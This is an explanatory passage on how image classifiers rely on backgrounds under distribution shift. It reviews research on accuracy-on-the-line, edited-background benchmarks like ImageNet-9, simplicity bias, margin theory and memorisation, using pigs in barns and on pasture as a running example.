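Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on both kinds of data. When they plotted each model's two scores against each other, the points lay almost exactly on a line for many kinds of shift. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models (R² = 0.996) on a second version of ImageNet's test set, and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years.

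The line generally ran below the diagonal, so models still lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount. Where Miller and colleagues varied the size of the training set, the length of training or the settings of the training procedure, the changes moved a model along the line but not above it. A new method that raises accuracy in new settings only as much as it raises ordinary accuracy therefore produces a better classifier, but not one that is especially good at handling change.

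The lines are straight only after a change of scale called the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues proved, for a simple model with two classes, that

probit(accuracy in the new setting) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(accuracy in the familiar setting)

Here the shift multiplies the distance between the two classes by α and the random spread within each class by γ. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions in the data grows, provided that the direction of the shift is random and unrelated to the classifier. In one of their simulations, α was 0.7 and γ was 1. A classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data would then have about 81.5% on shifted data, and one with 99% would have about 94.8%. The gap shrinks from 8.5 points to 4.2 although the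 shift is the same. The same difficulty came up with the Vision Transformer's small gap on hens and pigs.

Camera traps fit this pattern less well. On iWildCam, where Miller and colleagues used macro F1 instead of accuracy, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet and 54% among models trained only on iWildCam. The two groups also followed different lines, so two models with the same score at known cameras could be expected to score differently at new ones if only one had first been trained on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ImageNet's photographs, which people took from all sorts of angles, may help a model cope with viewpoints that a few hundred fixed cameras never provide. This explanation would fit the satellite results, where every picture is from overhead and earlier training on ImageNet did not change the line.

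On an older version of iWildCam, accuracy at known cameras was much more weakly related to accuracy at new ones. That version randomly split images from the known cameras between training and testing, so frames from the same burst often ended up in both. Nearly all the ImageNet-trained models scored well on the known cameras, probably because many test images were close copies of training images, but their scores at new cameras varied widely. The known-camera test would therefore have been almost useless for choosing a classifier for a new site. The current version separates the images by date.

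The relationship can fail for other reasons too. In a test on tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the correlation can turn negative, so that models that score better on familiar data tend to do worse after the shift. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data also contain many features that are irrelevant to the class. Camera-trap labels contain mistakes because some ecologists give every frame in a burst the same label, even if the animal has already left. Miller and colleagues removed some of these errors before their test, and the correlation they found on iWildCam was loose but positive.

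## How can the effect of the background be told apart from other differences?

Researchers isolate the effect of the background by editing photographs to put the same animal or object in several settings. Unedited photographs rarely allow this comparison because the light, the camera angle, the crowding and the animals themselves usually change along with the background, as they did in the farm pictures.

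Taking more photographs only gives a more precise measure of the combined effect of the background and other differences. Comparing only barn and pasture pictures with the same brightness, pose and size of animal helps in principle, but it leaves few photographs to compare. If half of the barn pictures had a match on each of five features, and the features were independent, only about 3% would match on all five. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) similarly criticize tests of object detectors in which natural variation changes several factors at once. Differences other than background could also affect results on CounterAnimal, a collection of unedited animal photographs sorted by common and uncommon background.

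### Cutting and pasting: ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a widely used set of edited pictures called ImageNet-9. They merged some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and kept photographs with exactly one hand-drawn box around an object. They then made a cut-out of the object by using a program called GrabCut to estimate which pixels in the box belonged to it.

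To get a background without the object, the researchers erased the whole box around it and filled the space with copies of a strip from the rest of the photograph. They avoided AI tools for filling gaps, because such a tool might have learned to fill a gap on a flower with an insect. They then pasted the cut-outs onto these backgrounds and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

The table shows how a ResNet-50 did on each version after training on unedited photographs of the nine classes. Random guessing would score 11%.

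| Version | What the picture shows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The unedited photograph | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | The object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | The object on black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | The object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | The object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2% |
| No-FG | The scene with a black silhouette of the object | 55.8% |
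| Only-BG-T | The scene with the object's box filled in | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | The scene with a black box over the object | 34.0% |

The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand, which is 14.3 points here. Accuracy fell by 20.7 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, but that figure includes any harm from the editing itself, such as rough edges. Mixed-Same has rough edges too, so comparing the two largely removes their effect. The gap slightly understates how much a wrong background lowers accuracy, because about one in nine random backgrounds comes from the right class by chance. Correcting for this gives about 16 points.

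Accuracy was also lower with a random background than with a black one (75.6% against 84.1%). The random background therefore seems to have led the model to choose the wrong class for some images, as well as removing a helpful clue.

The model's 43.6% accuracy on scenes without their objects shows that the surroundings contain usable information and that the model had learned some of it. It does not show how much the model relies on the surroundings when the object is present. The filled-in area also reveals the object's rough size, and a model trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on scenes without objects.

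Across ten models, the background gap was 6 to 14 points for the five trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for the five trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues conclude that more accurate models depend less on the background. Among the nine-class models, the gap shrank from 22.0 points for the least accurate to 13.0 for the most accurate. But a random background cut the odds of a correct answer by a similar factor for both, about 2.7 and 2.9 respectively, so most of that improvement may come from measuring in percentage points. The ImageNet models keep their advantage when measured by odds, with factors of 1.4 to 1.9. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training pictures explained much of this advantage.

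### Two figures that are easy to misread

Xiao and colleagues report that for 87.5% of the objects, they could find at least one background that made the model answer with the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case found by searching, so the percentage can be high even if each background rarely fools the model. If each background had a one in a thousand chance of fooling the model, independently of the others, trying 2,000 backgrounds would find one that fooled it for 86% of objects.

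The backgrounds also varied a lot in how often they misled the model. The most misleading insect scene led the model to classify 52% of the objects from other classes as insects, but most insect scenes did so much less often. In unedited photographs, the background clearly misled a model in only about 3% of cases.

They also found that a model needed the background to classify about 35% of the test pictures correctly, meaning that it named the unedited photograph correctly but failed when the same object appeared on a random background. This figure probably overstates how often the model needed the background, because accuracy also fell when the new background still suited the object. The model's accuracy was 86.0% on unedited photographs, 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the new background suited the object, and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, where it was random. About 12 of the 32 points lost on Mixed-Rand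 were therefore also lost on Mixed-Same.

### Does pasting itself cause the errors?

Pasting an object into a new scene can leave a visible edge, and the object's lighting, shadows, colour tone, scale or perspective may not fit the scene (*Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, 2026). In *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), even edges that looked subtle to people made detectors trained on pasted pictures substantially worse.

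Mixed-Same controls for some of this, but a bird cut from a photo of the sky probably blends better into another sky than into a living room. Mixed-Rand images may therefore have more conspicuous edges and stranger lighting, which could account for part of the background gap.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether pasting itself affects accuracy by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. A classifier passed if its number of correct answers on 800 pictures changed by no more than eight, or one percentage point. Of 20 ImageNet classifiers, 18 passed on the first set of photographs and 14 on a second set, so pasting alone changed the accuracy of six classifiers by more than one percentage point on the second set.

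The check is limited because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out, and because an object returned to its own scene always has the right lighting. Still, passing it makes rough edges a less likely explanation for a classifier's results. The 14 classifiers that passed scored 50.3% when Li paired eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background at random, and 43.7% on a fixed set of pairings chosen because other classifiers found them hard. Most of that drop came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

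Li also measured how much each background lowered accuracy compared with plain grey, averaged over 20 other classifiers. Accuracy on dogs never fell by more than about 2 points, while accuracy on cats fell by 24 points on grass but only 2 on a concrete wall. For horses, the closest to a farm animal in the test, it fell by 9 points on grass, 14.5 on a concrete wall and less than 1 against trees. An average over many classes is therefore a poor guide to how a barn background affects accuracy on pigs.

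Another control is to replace the background with a different one of the same type. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) applies this to vision-language models, using 23,176 pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, with the bird, its position and its size kept fixed. Changing the type of background, from land to water or the reverse, moved the score for the model's original answer 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as swapping in another scene of the same type. Replacing the background without changing the habitat therefore typically moved the score more than half as much as changing the habitat did.

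Other ways of editing have their own problems. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out part of a picture pushes predictions towards unrelated classes, so results on the versions of ImageNet-9 with black areas are harder to interpret. A vision transformer can avoid this problem because it can skip the patches that a researcher wants to remove. Image generators can draw a new background around an object, but some also redraw the object. *ObjectCompose* (2024) gives examples of an earlier method, LANCE, doing this.

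Zlotnikov and colleagues pasted single objects onto new scenes and found that five detectors missed between 90% and 227% more objects than before, while false alarms fell. They then sorted 36,335 objects in unedited photographs by how often each kind of object occurs in that kind of scene, and report the same tendency to miss objects in unusual scenes. Unedited photographs avoid the flaws that pasting introduces, but they mix several causes that pasting separates, so a result found in both is more convincing than a result found in only one. A less expected finding was that the detectors did best in moderately typical scenes and somewhat worse in the most typical ones.

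### Adding noise to the surroundings

A different test leaves the object in place and makes its surroundings harder to see. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) asked online workers whether the visual features a network used for each ImageNet class belonged to the object or to something around it. The workers judged 5,000 class-feature pairs and assigned 630 to the background or a separate object. For 15 classes, all five features they checked lay outside the object.

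The researchers used these judgements to mark the object's region in each picture. They then added random noise either outside the region, giving accuracy C, or inside it, giving accuracy S. A model that relies on the object should have a high C and a low S. But a model that copes well with noise will score highly on both, so they divided the difference by the largest one possible at the model's average accuracy ā = (C + S)/2:

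relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

For a ResNet-50, C was 84.5% and S was 57.6%. The difference of 26.9 points is 46% of the largest possible difference, so the score is 0.46.

Across 42 models, transformers averaged a score of 0.23 and convolutional networks 0.41. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers rely more on features outside the object. The underlying losses suggest that this conflicts less than it seems to with the farm test, where the one transformer had almost no gap. Noise outside the object lowered the accuracy of the transformer DeiT-B by 1.1 points, and noise on the object lowered it by 4.1, for a score of 0.22. VGG19, a close relative of one of the networks in the farm test, lost 11.4 and 48.9 points respectively and scored 0.48. DeiT-B could presumably still use information from both regions despite the noise, so its low score comes from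 comparing two small losses. It may give relatively more weight to the surroundings and still lose less accuracy when they change.

### Size and position

An animal that fills less of the picture leaves more room for background, and its own details are harder to see. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied these factors separately. They cut out the rectangle around each ImageNet object, filled the hole with an AI tool, and pasted the rectangle back at one of three sizes. It went in the centre or the top right corner, on its own scene or a random one. The results for one ResNet-50, which scored 80.2% on unedited photographs, were:

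| Share of the picture | Own scene, centre | Own scene, corner | Random scene, centre | Random scene, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

The object's size affected accuracy much more than its position. Shrinking a centred object from a quarter of the picture to a sixteenth lowered accuracy on its own scene by 26.6 points, whereas moving the large object to the corner lowered it by only 2.2. The background also had a larger effect when the object was small. A random scene lowered accuracy by 34.0 points for the small centred object and 16.6 for the large one. All three sizes are smaller than usual for ImageNet, where the object's bounding box covers about half of the picture on average.

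These measurements probably overstate the effect of the background. A pasted rectangle keeps a strip of its original scene, which blends in when the rectangle is put back into that scene but stands out in a random one. Fatima and colleagues did not include a random scene from the same class, which would have controlled for this. A random scene can also contain another object from the 1,000 possible answers, and the model may correctly name that object instead. The edited pictures still show that a fair comparison of hens in barns and on pasture must keep the birds at the same size. In a wide shot of a crowded shed, each hen is tiny, which could lower accuracy by itself and would also give the shed more influence on the answer.

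Orientation may matter even more. When Zlotnikov and colleagues left the background unchanged, detectors kept about 94% of their usual score after an object moved, 81% after it shrank and 57% after it rotated.

### Cues that persist inside a network

As a network processes an image, evidence from the background spreads to other locations. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran a classifier on two versions of a picture, one with a misleading cue (such as water behind a land bird) and one without it. They then repeated the run with the cue but, at a chosen layer, replaced the network's internal values at the cue's location with those from the clean version. If this undid the cue's effect on the answer, the effect still depended on that location at that layer.

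They measured how much of the effect disappeared:

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose the score for the model's first answer is 8 with the cue and 3 without it. If replacing the values at an early layer lowers the score to 4, W is (8 − 4)/(8 − 3) = 0.8, so the replacement removed 80% of the effect. If replacing the values at a later layer lowers the score to 7.5, W is 0.1.

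In 86 to 93% of the cases, W fell below a set threshold and stayed there. This typically happened 57 to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue had spread to other locations, including the area where the network represents the bird. Heat maps that show which parts of a picture influenced an answer often use a network's last layers. Such a map could highlight the bird even though some of the evidence there came from the water.

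Some spreading is inevitable, because each layer combines information from different parts of the picture. Wang and Lu also kept only the cases in which removing the cue clearly lowered the model's confidence, so their percentages do not show how often classifiers use such cues. The result mainly supports changing the background in the picture itself, before the network combines information about the background and the animal.

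### A two-by-two test for farm animals

The same approach could show how much of the farm gap comes from the background and how much from the animals' appearance. A researcher would cut free-range and factory-farmed pigs out of their photos and paste both kinds onto pastures and into barns. Even free-range pigs shown on pasture would be pasted onto a different pasture, so that every picture contained a pasted animal. No one appears to have run this test on farm animals, so the accuracies below are invented.

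| | Pasture | Barn |
|---|---|---|
| Free-range animals | 90% | 75% |
| Factory-farmed animals | 70% | 50% |

An ordinary comparison would include only free-range animals on pasture and factory-farmed animals in barns, and find a 40-point gap in accuracy. Adding free-range animals in barns and factory-farmed animals on pasture makes it possible to split that gap between the background and the type of animal. Moving from pasture to barn lowers accuracy by 15 points for free-range animals and 20 for factory-farmed animals, an average of 17.5. Switching from free-range to factory-farmed animals lowers it by 20 points on pasture and 25 in a barn, an average of 22.5. The two averages add up to the 40-point gap.

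Averaging is necessary because the result depends on the order of the changes. If the background changes first, it accounts for 15 points and the animal for 25. If the animal changes first, each accounts for 20. Giving both orders equal weight is the simplest case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among several causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a change in a model's performance among different shifts in the data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that economists have long used a related method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to break down gaps between groups.

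The design also limits the error from mismatched lighting. A sunlit pig looks wrong in a dim barn, as does a dimly lit pig on a bright pasture. Suppose this lowers accuracy by 5 points in each of the two mixed groups, and that without the mismatch their accuracies would be 80% and 75%. The background's share would still be the average of 10 and 25, which is 17.5 points, because the equal errors cancel. If the mismatch instead lowered accuracy by 10 points only for the free-range pigs in barns, the test would overstate the background's share by 5 points.

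The 22.5 points for appearance would include more than the effects of breed, age and docked tails. A pig cut from a barn photograph keeps the barn's lighting, and it may also keep a pose from the barn or lack a leg that was hidden behind another animal. The test would count the effect of that lighting as part of the animal's appearance, not the context. Adjusting every cut-out to the same brightness would reduce the problem, and pasting all animals at the same size would keep differences in scale from affecting the result.

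Crowding is harder to handle. If the barn backgrounds contained other pigs, a classifier could give the right answer without using the pasted pig. The backgrounds would therefore have to be empty barns, which lack one of the most obvious features of a factory farm. A researcher could add crowding as a third factor by pasting one, ten or fifty pigs into both pastures and barns. Some or all of the 17.5 points could also be due to animals simply being harder to see in barns. Pasting the same pigs into other dim, cluttered interiors, such as warehouses, would give a rough idea of how much of the loss is specific to barns.

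## Why do classifiers learn the setting along with the animal?

Classifiers learn the setting because it helps them predict the labels of their training photographs, and nothing in ordinary training discourages them from using it. It is harder to explain why a network relies on the background when the animal alone would be enough for the right answer. Researchers have proposed several explanations and tested them mainly on simple or artificial data.

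### How photographs reach a dataset

A photograph of a pig ends up in a dataset like ImageNet only if someone takes it and puts it online, a search for the class name returns it, and the people checking the results keep it. Each stage can favour outdoor pigs. Few people can take pictures inside a pig shed, search engines probably rank a photo of one pig in good light above a photo of a crowded pen, and the people checking the results can more easily confirm that a clear picture shows a pig.

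These preferences multiply. Suppose 98% of a country's pigs live indoors, roughly the American share, but only 5% of the pig photographs in a dataset (an invented figure) show pigs indoors. The odds that a pig is outdoors are then 1 to 49 in the country and 19 to 1 in the dataset, so an outdoor pig was 19 × 49 = 931 times as likely to end up in the dataset as an indoor one. Three stages that each favoured outdoor pigs about tenfold would produce a difference this large. No one seems to have measured the preference at any of these stages for farm animals.

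Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spuriosity Rankings* that more photographs from the same sources would have the same skew. They scored ImageNet pictures by how strongly each one shows the cues that usually accompany its class, such as water for otters. They compared the accuracy of 89 models on the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures. All the models did worse when the usual cues were missing, and the drop in accuracy for each class was similar across models. Wang and colleagues conclude that such drops depend far more on a model's training data than on its training method.

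The similarity between models suggests a common cause, but the training data may not be the only one. The models were also tested on the same pictures, and an otter on land may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

### What ordinary training rewards

An invented example shows how much a setting can affect the answer. Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show hogs and half show other classes. Grass appears with 95% of the hogs and 30% of the other classes, and an indoor scene with 5% and 70%. Suppose also that, within each class, the view of the animal is independent of the setting. Bayes' rule then gives:

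odds of "hog" = prior odds × (how many times likelier this view is if the animal is a hog) × p(setting | hog) / p(setting | other)

Hogs make up half the pictures, so the prior odds of a hog are 1. Suppose the classifier has a weak view of the animal, one that is five times as likely if the animal is a hog as if it isn't. On grass, the odds of a hog are then 5 × 0.95/0.30 = 15.8, a probability of 94%. Indoors, they are 5 × 0.05/0.70 = 0.36, a probability of 26%.

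| View of the animal | Times likelier under "hog" | Probability of "hog" on grass | Probability of "hog" indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 94% | 26% |
| Clear | 50 | 99% | 78% |
| Very clear | 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

As the evidence about the animal improves, the difference between the two settings shrinks from 68 points to 21 and then to about 1. But the setting keeps the same weight, because the odds of "hog" are always 44 times as high on grass as indoors.

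Ordinary training pushes a model towards these probabilities because they lower its loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. Of the indoor training pictures with a weak view, 26% show hogs. A model that gives "hog" a probability of 26% for all of them has an average loss of 0.58. A model that ignored the setting would give "hog" 83% (odds of 5 to 1) and have an average loss of 1.37 on the same pictures.

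The 26% is therefore the right answer for this dataset, but it would be wrong if the frequencies changed. If 95% of hogs were indoors and the other classes stayed at 70%, the same weak view in a barn would justify an 87% probability of a hog.

The weight of a cue also depends on the other classes. Wang and colleagues found that models did worse on some classes when the usual cue was present, because the cue was even more strongly associated with a different class.

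The example's least realistic assumption is that the view of the animal is independent of the setting. Poor light in a barn would make weak views more common there, so more of the indoor hogs would belong in the table's first row.

### A preference for simple features

In the table, the setting hardly matters once the view is very clear. A trained network can still depend entirely on a cue it doesn't need, as Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. If one class always has positive values and the other always has negative values, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands, it needs four.

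The researchers trained networks on artificial data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which determined the class perfectly. They then made a feature useless by shuffling its values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could use the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy when the data contained no simple one.

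A version with pictures gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, always a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit, although one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. In another test, Shah and colleagues limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%.

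They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. During training, the network's weights on the simple feature grew large, while those on the complex feature stayed close to their random starting values.

For hogs, this explanation requires grass to be simpler than the animal. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious cues are simple in this sense. It seems likely for grass, because its green texture looks similar across much of the picture, whereas a hog's shape changes with its pose and the camera angle. But nobody can count the straight pieces needed to separate hogs from other animals in real photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier studies used partly artificial pictures because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

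*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how well it indicates the class, from its availability, or how readily a network picks it up. The digit in these experiments was high on both. Grass may be easy to pick up, but it does not perfectly predict the class if even a few training hogs stand in barns, and networks trained on photographs often learn features of the object as well. The two properties may also be hard to separate in practice, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label rose.

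A bias toward simplicity could make a classifier less accurate on some pictures even without a shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), this bias can widen the performance gap between groups that are equally common in the training data if one group is more complex for the model to learn, as barn pictures may be.

### Margins and group sizes

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for reasons why classifiers would use the background even in very easy tasks. They assumed that the object's features determine the class perfectly, vary in the same way in every setting, and are unrelated to the background within each class. The background had only two values in training, such as grass and sand, and the model received it separately from the object. Their theorems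 cover linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and choose a class by the sign of the total.

In the simplest case, one number is enough to tell a cow from a camel. A linear classifier trained indefinitely approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. This boundary does not depend on the background, no matter how few cows in the training images stand on sand.

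Because real cows vary, a classifier can learn to use the ground as well as the animal. In tests on pictures, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate many images than to separate a few. They suspect this is because larger collections contain more difficult examples. The boundary with the largest margin uses the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If the classifier uses only the animal, those weights must be large enough for all the images. If it also gives some weight to the ground, that weight helps separate cows on grass from camels on sand, and the animal's weights only have to be large enough for the exceptions, such as cows on sand. When there are few exceptions, using both requires less total weight than using the animal alone.

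Let r be the size of the animal weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the background has the value +1 or −1, its weight b satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, b is at least 0.6. Changing the ground then changes the score by at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an image that had a score of 1. If r is 0.9, b is at most 0.11, and the same image would still be classified correctly. When r is between about 0.25 and 0.5, the formula barely limits b, since both 0 and 1 are possible.

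Nagarajan and colleagues found similar failures in neural networks. They added a line to small photographs of animals and vehicles, whose colour depended partly on the class. When this association changed in the test, a ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more. In another experiment, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more when every test picture was green. This resembles a dataset in which barns are rare for all animals, although they traced the loss to a subtler association between the label and the colour channels.

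The number of images in each group has a separate effect, because training stops after a limited time. At the start, all images have about the same loss, so the first step changes the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of images in which the background matches the class. This is 0.9 if p is 95% and zero if p is 50%. Later steps can undo this change only very slowly. For datasets where the boundary with the largest margin would ignore the background, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's influence relative to the animal's falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the relative influence left after 1,000 steps would therefore take about a million steps.

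To isolate this effect, the researchers made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that matched the class and one with the opposite cue. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't move the largest-margin boundary, because it adds no new examples to separate. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still lost more accuracy when the cue changed than networks trained on the balanced one.

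### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can classify every training image correctly, even those that show an animal in an unusual setting, without learning to recognise the animal in new settings. It can memorise the unusual images from incidental details that appear in no other picture. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest images to memorise.

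Suppose, with invented figures, that a training set has 10,000 images. In 500 of them, the ground is typical of a different animal, and in 2,000, the animal is too unclear to identify. A network that relies on the ground has to memorise 500 images, compared with 2,000 for one that relies on the animal. If the ground were misleading in half the images, a network that relied on it would have to memorise 5,000, so relying on the animal would take less memorising.

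This argument depends on the setting being clearer evidence than the animal, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues assumed that the animal is perfect evidence. The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues applies only in an extreme case, where the background cue has very little noise and is misleading in no more than one image in 2,001. A large enough linear model then misclassifies at least two-thirds of the images in its worst group. A small one can keep its worst-group error below a quarter if training gives the rare groups extra weight.

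The researchers also trained models of different sizes on two sets of pictures, again giving extra weight to the rare groups. In the first set, the task was to tell blond from non-blond celebrities, and blond men were the smallest group. The smallest network got 25.6% of its worst group wrong, while networks large enough to make no training errors got more than 60% wrong. In the second set, which showed birds pasted onto land or water, the best small model got 26.6% of its worst group wrong, while the best large model got 42.4% wrong.

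Under ordinary training, the worst group fared badly at every model size, so these results don't show that larger models do more harm there. Larger size also did harm only when the data were skewed. In simulations with groups of equal size, the large models did better on the worst group than the small ones.

A classifier can memorise training pictures even when the animal alone is enough to label every one correctly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a model that had a perfect feature available but used a shortcut wherever it worked and overfitted to the remaining examples. Its final training loss was about one billionth, so the problem was not that training had stopped too early. The shortcut had larger values than the perfect feature, so the weights on it changed faster. Grass that covers most of a picture might have a similar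 advantage over a small hog.

Two papers looked for memorised exceptions inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons, the network's basic units, strongly affected training accuracy on rare groups but had little effect on common ones. In *FairDropout* (2025), researchers switched off the neurons that mattered most for individual training images from a rare group. This raised test accuracy on the worst-performing group in about 75% of cases. Memorising these images seems to have made the network worse at recognising others like them.

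### How exceptions and more data change the result

Recent theory suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how many exceptions the training data contain. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input works as a shortcut because it matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples.

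They proved that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first. Both features grow at a similar rate at first, but the shortcut gets a large head start. Once the shortcut gives the right answer for most examples, those examples have a small loss and contribute little to further learning, so the true feature stalls. If λ shrinks towards zero quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the true rule.

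However, in simulations where exceptions made up a large enough fixed share of the data, the network learned the true feature later in training and eventually classified both groups correctly. It also kept the shortcut, in a separate set of neurons.

A simplified calculation for a single neuron shows how exceptions affect the pace. While the true feature is still weak, the shortcut's score settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ). With 5% exceptions this is 2.94, which corresponds to a confidence of 95%, exactly as often as the shortcut is right. The true feature then grows at a rate of

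2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The network learns the true rule at a rate of 0.28 when 5% of the dataset is exceptions, but about three times more slowly, at 0.09, when only 1% is.

This qualifies the results of Shah and colleagues, whose main experiments had no examples where the simple feature gave the wrong label. But LaBonte and Muthukumar trained their networks on new examples at every step, so the networks could not memorise them. A classifier that sees the same fifty indoor hogs repeatedly could memorise them, and training would then do much less to teach it what hogs look like. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that networks learn the spurious feature faster at first, but the proof assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two kinds of feature.

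Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the preferred feature also depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per image

N is the number of training images, and the extra bits measure how far the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose a background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per image, while an animal rule takes 10,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The background rule is cheaper up to 22,500 images, and the animal rule is cheaper beyond that. Now suppose a third rule combines the animal with detailed knowledge of many settings, takes 50,000 bits and wastes nothing. Above 400,000 images, it becomes the cheapest of all. (These figures are invented too.)

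More data can therefore first reduce a network's dependence on the setting and later increase it again. Marty and colleagues observed both changes in networks trained on coloured handwritten digits, some with watermarks that also indicated the answer. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory for data in which the researchers built in each cue and controlled its complexity. Photographs contain many overlapping cues, and no one has worked out where the switching points would be for hogs and grass.

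### When is using context a mistake?

Using context is often sensible. Most people would take a distant brown speck in a field for a cow and the same speck at sea for a boat, and they would usually be right. Context can help classifiers too, which may partly explain why the ResNet-50 tested by Xiao and colleagues did better on objects with a suitable background than with a black one.

In the hog example, suppose that five in six hogs look like pigs in blurred pictures, and so do one in six other objects. A classifier that uses only the shape is right 83.3% of the time. If it also uses the setting, with the percentages given earlier, it is right 87.1% of the time on pictures from the same dataset. But it now answers "hog" only when it sees a pig-like shape on grass, so its accuracy on indoor hogs falls from 83.3% to zero. In clear pictures, where 98% of hogs and 2% of other objects look like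 pigs, the shape always decides the answer, so using the setting doesn't change the accuracy.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for a type of statistical model, in which relying partly on a spurious feature can reduce error on familiar data. A model that ignores context may therefore do slightly worse on the standard test.

Using the setting is an error only when the link between setting and class changes. For a camera fixed in a pig barn, pen rails and a concrete floor would be good evidence that a blurred shape is a pig. They would mislead the classifier if the farmer moved the camera to a calf shed.

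## Do models trained on web-scale data still depend on the background?

Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images still lose accuracy when the background changes, although the best-known test probably exaggerates the background's role. Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, and its successors learn from far larger collections of images and text.

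### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists measures how well an image and a text match. Training uses batches of web images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and vice versa.

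For zero-shot classification, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "A photo of hog", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches the image.

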